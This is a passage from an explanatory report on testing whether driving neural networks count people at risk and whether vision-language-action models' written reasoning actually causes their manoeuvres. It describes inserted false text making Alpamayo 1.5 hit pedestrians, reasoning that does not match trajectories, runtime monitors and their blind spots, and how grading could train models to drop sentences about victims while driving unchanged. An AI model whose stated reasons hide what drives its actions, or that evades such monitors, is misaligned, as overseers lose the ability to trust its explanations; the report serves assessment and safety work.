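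The most useful result for an assessor is a comparison of how much a feature changed when the team edited the image and how much braking changed when they raised that feature directly, without editing the image. If the network brakes for a new pedestrian because of that feature, the two measurements should agree.

A feature's response to an edit agreed only weakly with its effect on braking. Across the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, the two had the same direction in 61% of cases, while chance would give about 50%. The correlation was 0.172, which means that a feature's response explained about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. Gagvani and colleagues call the effects moderate and note that some features that respond to the image don't clearly affect braking. Many features that respond to a pedestrian may therefore have little effect on how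 the car reacts to her.

A feature's name can also be misleading. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes the team tried, more reliably than raising any other feature, even though it belongs to the group that is most active when the car is driving fast and straight. Features that accompanied sharper bends in ordinary driving more often than not produced gentler bends when the team raised them. A feature that is active during swerves therefore may not be what causes them.

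Some of the weakness may come from the edits. In one failed case, the editor put the new pedestrian on the pavement, away from the car's path. In another, it added an oddly placed stop sign and deleted some parked cars. The tests were also open-loop, so the planner drew trajectories for recorded scenes but never drove along them. They therefore couldn't show whether a small change in braking would have grown or faded as the car moved.

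### Features tied to separate scores

A network that gives each trajectory several scores is easier to examine than one that gives a single score. GTRS, a research model, has a separate output for most parts of the PDM score, the benchmark formula for rating trajectories. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) placed a sparse autoencoder just before those outputs. To find out which of the autoencoder's features affected which score, they replaced one feature at a time with its average value and measured how much each output changed.

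One group of features was active when a car was driving ahead. These features influenced all the scores, including those for progress, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights, although they might be expected to affect only the collision scores. The network probably picked up an incidental link to traffic lights in training, since a stationary car ahead often means a red light. For trajectories that would run into the car ahead, the same features had a much stronger effect on the collision scores, as they should.

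A similar coincidence could easily mislead someone testing whether a car counts casualties. Groups of pedestrians gather at crossings, so a feature that is stronger for five people than for one may represent a crossing. Strengthening the feature would make the car brake, and an assessor might take that as proof that the car's decision depends on how many people are at risk.

The two researchers then suppressed features that seemed to cause errors. Feature 177 had a harmful influence on several scores, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. Setting all three to zero, without retraining the network, had these effects on a scale from 0 to 1:

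| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original network scored 0.524 overall, so adding the autoencoder had lowered performance somewhat, but the altered network still beat the original. The benchmark scores the chosen trajectories by its own rules rather than by the network's predictions, so the three features clearly affected the driving, though what they represented is less clear. The altered network made less progress, and more cautious driving leads to fewer collisions whatever the reason for the caution. Suppressing three random features would be a useful comparison, but the published table doesn't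 include it.

The PDM score's collision term does not depend on the number of victims, so a feature tied to GTRS's output for that term is more likely to track whether the car will hit someone than how many people it will hit.

In iPad, the other model in the study, removing the rear camera changed none of the features, so that camera contributes no information about the people in a car close behind. Removing inputs is an easy way to find out which people a network cannot be counting.

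### What would count as a casualty estimate

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires an explanation of a vision model to make sense to people, hold up in controlled experiments and allow precise changes to the model's behaviour. To show by this standard that a driving model estimates casualties, researchers would have to find one or a few features that track the number of people at risk separately from their size and distance, and show that altering those features changes the manoeuvre.

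Size and distance are hard to separate from number, because more people normally fill more of the image. But a person twice as far away covers a quarter of the area, so these three scenes can do it:

| Scene | Number of people | Total area in the image |
|---|---|---|
| One person at 5 m | 1 | A |
| One person at 10 m | 1 | A/4 |
| Four people at 10 m, not overlapping | 4 | A |

A feature for area responds equally to one person at 5 m and four people at 10 m. A feature for distance responds equally to one person and four people at 10 m. Only a feature for number responds equally to one person at either distance and more strongly to four people. *Subitizing with Variational Autoencoders* (2018) achieved this kind of separation with synthetic images unrelated to driving. One internal value of its network responded to the number of objects and hardly at all to their size, while another tracked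 their area.

Testing a network on too few images can make its units look sensitive to number when they are not. An earlier study reported that 9.6% of the units in one layer of an object-recognition network were number-sensitive. It controlled for total area, density and the outline of the group, but used only 336 images to test 37,632 units. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis on an untrained network with random weights, and 12.8% of its units met the same criterion. When they used more than ten times as many images, the number-sensitive units in the trained network disappeared. An assessor should run the same search on an untrained copy of the driving network and discount any kind of unit that appears at a similar rate in both.

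The feature must also track people at risk, not everyone in view. Adding four pedestrians on the far pavement should not change it. In a network that scores each trajectory separately, the feature should be strong for a trajectory through a group of pedestrians and weak for one that misses them. GTRS suits this test well because its autoencoder produces a separate list of features for each trajectory. In the Purdue planner, the autoencoder is applied to activity from before the planner drafts any trajectories, so an assessor could find a count of people ahead in its features, but not a prediction of how many each trajectory would hit.

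The decisive step is to change the feature while keeping the scene the same. With one person ahead, the assessor raises the feature to the strength it normally has for five. If the car is counting people, it should now swerve about as often as it does for a real group of five, and lowering the feature in a scene with five should have the opposite effect. Changing other features by the same amount should not have these effects. This step is needed because researchers may be able to read a number from a network that does not use it, a distinction drawn in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of vision networks that count.

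A feature that passed all of these tests would show that the network counts people at risk. To estimate expected harm, the feature would also have to rise with the probability of a collision and the speed of impact, so that five people hit at walking pace need not outweigh one hit at 80 km/h.

### The nearest experiments so far

Nobody appears to have published this test on a network that drives. The Purdue team's edits add or remove a pedestrian, but the study and its appendices never compare groups of different sizes. Motzkus and Bernhard's study doesn't vary the number of people at risk either.

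The closest work to this is a University of Limerick study, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built simulated street scenes that were identical except for the number of pedestrians, from none to four, at distances from 5 to 50 m. They showed the scenes to six small vision-language models and trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the number from each model's internal activity. At 5 m, the probes on the last layer were right 82% to 89% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The probes were less accurate at longer distances, and slightly less accurate for pedestrians, who can overlap, than for traffic barrels in a row.

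The team then pushed the activity from "one person" towards "two people" and asked for a description of the scene. In five of the models, the description changed as intended in 74% to 98% of valid cases. In the sixth, which its makers had tuned for driving, the description changed in only 3 of 38, although the probes could read the number from its activity almost as well. This model also tended to produce stock phrases about the car moving forward. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the tuning may have weakened the link between the count and the output, but they didn't search thoroughly for the best way to push the activity.

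These models described scenes but did not steer a vehicle. The probes may partly have measured how much of the image the pedestrians filled rather than how many there were, since four pedestrians fill more of the image than one at the same distance, and the team trained a separate probe for each distance. But their scenes include one pedestrian at 5 m and four at 10 m, so other researchers could use them to compare number and area.

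*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced a model's internal representations of one to four black stones with background noise, and the model's answer almost always dropped by exactly the number of stones whose representations were replaced. *Counting Circuits* (2026) traced a counting mechanism in vision-language models that is largely shared across several visual tasks. A driving VLA built on such a model could well inherit the ability to count, but its trajectories would not necessarily depend on that ability.

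Jeon and colleagues tested whether internal changes affected a network's driving plan, but the changes concerned vehicles' positions rather than numbers of people. They altered the network's prediction of where another vehicle would go, then used a probe to read the network's plan for its own car. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a network trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning and 40 of 64 for a third model that predicts traffic. They never had a car drive the altered plans. In simulated crashes, the first two networks clearly represented the danger from the other vehicle only in the last second, which leaves little time to account for how many people are inside it.

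If an assessor runs the full test and finds no such feature, the network may still contain a count. It could spread the count over dozens of weak features, or encode it in a form that a sparse autoencoder misses. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026), which also applies the method to driving models, states that it doesn't fully separate causes. Paired scenes avoid this weakness because they measure the manoeuvre itself. If the car treats one person and five alike in enough well-chosen pairs, any count inside the network has little effect on what the car does in scenes of that kind.

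All these experiments used research models rather than the network from a deployed car. A robotaxi has more sensors than the Purdue planner, which has a single camera, and usually has a safety layer after the network. Its maker also retrains the network regularly. An assessor would need the company's current weights and simulator, and would have to repeat the test after each retraining because a feature with the same number may represent something else in the next version.

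## Whether a model's written reasoning explains its manoeuvre

A driving VLA writes a reason before each manoeuvre, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk". That sentence helps to explain the manoeuvre only if writing it helped to cause the manoeuvre. Reading these sentences therefore may not replace searching the network's internal activity for a count of people, though it looks much easier.

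The camera image might instead produce the sentence and the braking separately. The two would then agree nearly every time, even though deleting the sentence would not change the braking. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA survey of 171 papers, warns that text can look like reasoning when a separate planner produced the action.

### Replacing the text and keeping the scene

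To find out whether the text matters, researchers intercept it:

1. The model processes a scene normally, and they record its text and its trajectory.
2. They replace the text, keeping the images, the car's past motion and the random noise the same.
3. The model computes a new trajectory from the replacement.
4. They measure the distance between the two trajectories.

The act of inserting text might disturb the model whatever the words are. Researchers can check this by putting the model's own text back by the same method, which should reproduce the original trajectory exactly. The model may also react to unfamiliar wording, so a second control is a paraphrase, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. If D is the average distance between corresponding points on two trajectories, the effect of meaning is

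effect = D(changed meaning, original) − D(paraphrase, original)

In a made-up example, changing "stop" to "keep going" moves the trajectory by 0.9 m on average, and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m. The change of meaning then accounts for the 0.6 m difference.

Both controls help rule out false effects, but they don't show whether the method would detect a real one. If the inserted text never reached the part of the network that computes the trajectory, putting the model's own text back would also change nothing. Before concluding that text has no influence, researchers need to show that their method can change the trajectory in at least one case.

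### Uber's tests of ORION and Alpamayo 1.5

In *VLADriveBench*, a June 2026 study from Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues ran such tests in CARLA, an open driving simulator. When they put each model's own text back, the trajectory didn't change in any of 24 experiments.

One of the models, ORION, is a research model that describes the scene, lists important objects and then recommends an action. Its text usually agreed with its driving. Within 10 m of a crossing pedestrian, its text and driving were consistent over 92% of the distance, compared with 47% for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. An assessor who only compared text with driving would have trusted ORION's explanations more than Alpamayo's.

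The researchers then took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. They did the same with its words in random order, and with a single word, "depicts", repeated over and over:

| Text inserted into ORION | Steps at which the planned distance fell | Average change over 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| Same words, shuffled | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
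| "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text affected ORION's trajectory, but not through its meaning. Of the texts the researchers wrote themselves, only an instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual.

The meaning of the sentence affected Alpamayo 1.5's driving plans. On the empty road, a sentence about a car ahead shortened the distance it planned to cover in the next 2 seconds by 0.39 m on average, and a sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 m. An instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. These changes are small for a single plan, since 0.39 m in 2 seconds corresponds to extra braking of about 0.2 m/s², and an emergency stop takes about 8 m/s². But the model makes a new plan several times a second, and the sentence was present each time, so the effect accumulated. After 5.9 seconds, the car had travelled 20 m less than normal with the sentence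 about a car ahead, and 15 m less with the sentence about a pedestrian.

Nguyen and colleagues next put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate. Without the text, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Four trials per case is very few, but it is worrying that the false text caused the most collisions when the obstacle was a person.

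### The KAIST study

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026), a study from the South Korean university KAIST, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues used recordings of real driving. They changed the meaning of a model's text by having a language model rewrite the decision (turning "nudge left" into "nudge right", for instance), negating it with a fixed template, or replacing it with a decision from another scene. They also deleted the text and filled its place with meaningless characters.

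This table gives each effect, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase, as a share of how far the trajectory moved when the researchers blanked the model's cameras:

| Change to the text | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten decision | 19% | 15% | 10% | −1% |
| Negated decision | 18% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Decision from another scene | 14% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
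| Meaningless filler | 3% | 1% | 17% | 8% |
| No text | 0% | 7% | 26% | 7% |

The first three columns come from the same set of NVIDIA recordings, and ORION's comes from another dataset. AutoVLA, a research model that outputs its trajectory as a continuation of its text, responded far more to losing the text than to any change in its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, drove almost the same without any text but changed course when the text gave a different decision.

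The researchers also checked whether each model's path went to the side named in its own, unedited text. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and in 66 of 74 from the recordings used for Alpamayo. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155, about what chance would give. So again, AutoVLA's paths matched its text more often, even though AutoVLA responded less to the text's meaning.

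In a third test, Manalu and colleagues digitally removed an object that the model had named as its reason. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the object, which suggests that Alpamayo's and AutoVLA's reasons depend on what the cameras record. But the path didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same.

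### Why three studies disagree about Alpamayo 1.5

The third study, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, September 2026), found that Alpamayo 1.5 produced nearly the same trajectory for each of five conflicting written reasons. The reasons, inserted into one real scene of a car accelerating through a green light, were caution near a pedestrian, an emergency stop for a red light, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. This was a side experiment, as the paper mainly tests whether models can answer questions about cause and effect in traffic.

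This evidence is much weaker than that from the other two studies because it comes from a single scene. The result is also odd, because the five trajectories stayed together even when the researchers removed both the camera images and the car's past motion, which left little input except the text. Either the text has no influence in that scene, or the inserted text never reached the network that computes the trajectory. The prompts for the benchmark's main trajectory tests ask Alpamayo to type out its waypoints, whereas in normal use its action expert produces them. If the side experiment also had Alpamayo type out its waypoints, it tested a different process from the one that normally turns text into a trajectory.

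The Uber and KAIST results are easier to reconcile. Alpamayo learned from real camera images, so CARLA's simulated images probably influence it less, and the text more. Nguyen and colleagues say the effects they measured are likely to be upper bounds. They also tested false reasons on an empty road, whereas the KAIST recordings often showed other vehicles, barriers and lights that competed with the text for influence.

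The two studies' results are also closer than they look, because they are reported on different scales. The 19% share looks small because it is measured against a drastic change, blanking the cameras. In metres, the effects are of similar size. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did, and the extra braking of 0.2 m/s² in Uber's test would shift the end of a 6.4-second path, the length that Alpamayo plans, by about 4 m.

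The KAIST distance, however, shows only that the path moved when the direction in the text changed from left to right, not that it moved to the right. Uber measured whether the planned distance got shorter or longer, which is better evidence that the car did what the text described.

The figure of 71 out of 155 probably makes Alpamayo 1.5 look worse than it is. Manalu and colleagues judged each path by which side it ended on. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still finish well to the right of where it was pointing. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes such a case. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin, and its path ended 6.6 m to the right of its initial heading. Relative to the centre of the lane, however, the path went from 0.96 m right to 0.54 m left, which matches the stated nudge.

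AutoVLA's paths may suffer less from this problem. On the dataset with 202 scenes, its typical "left" and "right" paths ended about 7 m apart, which suggests full turns that a gentle bend couldn't disguise. In Yu and colleagues' study, people compared Alpamayo 1.5's paths with the road itself and found a mismatch in 26 of 100 cases. That sample covered all kinds of manoeuvre and left out texts that misdescribed the scene, so the result isn't a direct correction, but the mismatch rate is well below 50%.

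### Training a model to do what it writes

Developers can reward a model for matching its trajectory to its text, as NVIDIA did with Alpamayo 1.5. This seems to have strengthened the text's influence. In Uber's tests on single plans, inserted sentences had three to five times as much effect on Alpamayo 1.5 as on the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which had no such training. Version 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, which may also contribute to the difference.

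Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that matching the final action is too weak a test, because the steps before it may be false or unconnected. They trained a critic called Pinocchio to check five links:

- whether the description fits the camera image;
- whether the justification follows from the description;
- whether the chosen action follows from the justification;
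- whether the trajectory carries out that action;
- whether the trajectory also fits the justification.

The critic learned from labels by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. The team then used the critic's scores as a reward to train a driving model. On about 20,000 recorded scenes from Germany, all five links held in 61% of cases for this model and 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate trajectories. The average path error rose from 4.17 to 4.32 m.

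They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 images. The new model gave a correct reason and a matching response in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), against 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5, which is very weak evidence of better driving. In one edited image, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

Such training makes a model's explanations more consistent, but it doesn't prove that they describe how the model chose its trajectory. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model could pass all five checks and still compute its trajectory without using the text. An assessor would still have to replace the text and see whether the trajectory changes.

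The consistency reward may also make a model reason worse about unfamiliar situations. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37% of Chembu and colleagues' questions correctly, below the 46% expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason 2, from the family of general models on which NVIDIA built Alpamayo, answered 71% correctly. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward ties Alpamayo's reasoning to familiar trajectories. This is a guess based on three differently trained models, and nobody retrained Alpamayo without the reward to check it.

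### Checking the text while the car drives

A separate program can compare each sentence of the model's reasoning with the planned path and raise an alarm when they don't match. To see whether this would be useful, Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of text and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5, in simulated scenes built from real drives, and labelled them by hand. A third of the texts were unreliable, mostly because they described something that wasn't there or wasn't clearly visible.

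Among the 100 reliable texts, trajectories that didn't match their text were more often unsafe (seven of 26) than those that did (two of 74). The best automatic monitor, which used Claude Opus 5.5 and was given the shape of the lane, detected 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms. A simpler monitor, which matched fixed action labels, detected nine and raised 13 false alarms. The simpler monitor was the researchers' reconstruction of the check behind NVIDIA's training reward. If NVIDIA's own check is similar, training may have rewarded many trajectories that didn't match their text.

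The monitors' speed is a problem in an emergency. Alpamayo makes a plan ten times a second in this setup, but one of the better monitors typically took 3.75 seconds to judge one. A car at 50 km/h travels 52 m in that time. The fastest monitor that was accurate enough to be useful took about a tenth of a second, but it raised 22 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs.

A monitor of this kind checks whether the model's manoeuvre matches its written reasoning, not whether the manoeuvre is ethical. If a model wrote that it would steer into one person to avoid five and then did so, the monitor would not flag it.

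### Language models that answer crash dilemmas

Many studies ask a language model whom a self-driving car should save, without having the model drive. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote 640 dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine survey. The model has to save one of two groups, each of one to five people. They put each dilemma to most models five times, and asked again, up to ten times, if a model refused or answered in the wrong format.

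A second language model sorted the reasons that models gave for their choices into 16 types, eight about consequences (such as saving the most lives) and eight about duties (such as treating everyone equally or obeying the law). Models tended to give more reasons about duties when they reasoned before choosing, and shifted towards consequences when they chose first and explained afterwards. The kind of justification a model gives for the same dilemma can therefore depend on when the researcher asks for it, which is a good reason not to treat either justification as the cause of the choice.

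Every model gave more weight to consequences when the groups differed in size, and more capable models did so more strongly. An assessor who read only those answers might conclude that a car built on such a model would count casualties.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on something else can easily change such answers. The researchers used economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma to train two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one to pursue its own interest and one to act as it would want everybody to act. Neither was trained on driving, and both gave answers that consistently favoured saving more lives in a crash. But when the scenario put family members in the car, the self-interested version's answers showed less willingness to buy a car that would sacrifice them, while the other version's did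 not.

An answer like "save the five" does not specify a manoeuvre. Like the Moral Machine's scenes, the question supplies facts that a real car would have to estimate and allows only two outcomes. The answer is also text, which may have little effect on the part of a driving model that produces the trajectory.

Training a language model to drive can also change its answers, as the fall from 71% to 37% suggests, so an assessor can't assume that a driving model would give the same answers as the language model it was trained from. Accuracy on the questions also had almost no correlation (−0.1) with error in the planned path across the 13 models that Chembu and colleagues tested.

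Their benchmark also compares what a model says with the path it plans. Each prompt describes a change to the scene, such as a person stepping onto the crossing, and the model has to say whether it would need to react and plan a path. ORION planned essentially the same path as before in 98.7% of 1,000 cases. The described pedestrian wasn't in the images, so this doesn't show that ORION would ignore a real one. But it does mean that describing five pedestrians to a driving model is a poor way to test what it would do if its cameras saw them.

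### What an assessor can infer from text about casualties

Suppose a driving model writes "steer right, fewer people there" and steers right. That is a good reason to investigate, but the sentence might be false, or might have had no influence on the path. An assessor can test both by combining replaced text with paired scenes, in which only the number of people changes. The model first drives each scene with its own text. The assessor then swaps the two texts, so that each scene runs with the sentence written for the other. With invented results:

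| People ahead | Text written for | Car swerves |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | 10% |
| Five | Five | 25% |
| Five | One | 22% |
| One | Five | 13% |

The car swerves 15 percentage points more often for five people than for one. When there are five people but the text was written for one, 12 of those points remain, so the text explains little of how the number of people affects the car's path. If the third row were 12% and the fourth 23%, the text would account for most of the effect.

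Swapping a sentence may also change the command, for instance from "brake" to "swerve". To test the effect of the number, the assessor should change only the number, for instance from "brake for the pedestrian ahead" to "brake for the five pedestrians ahead". If the path changes, that would show that the number in the text affects it, but not that the model is estimating injuries.

If a model never writes about casualties, that is weak evidence that it doesn't count them. Alpamayo writes one short sentence, and NVIDIA didn't include the number of people among the details it suggested to its labellers. A model trained on such sentences would seldom mention numbers even if its path depended on them. The omission is stronger evidence if the model often writes "two pedestrians" or "a group of children" in ordinary traffic but never mentions numbers when a crash is close.

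Training can also teach a driving model to leave out sentences about choosing victims while its trajectories stay the same, if the people or models that grade its written reasoning give low scores to such sentences. An assessor should therefore ask for the grading instructions and run the paired scenes both with and without the text. Alpamayo 1.5 suits this test because deleting its text hardly changed its driving in the KAIST study.

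Nobody appears to have published a test that varies the number of people mentioned in a driving model's text. Uber's scenes each contained one critical feature, and the KAIST team removed one object at a time. Both tested models that anyone can download. Someone assessing a commercial car would first have to find out whether the text comes from the network that steers. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control, so a sentence from such a model in one of its cars might describe an emergency that a faster network had already dealt with.
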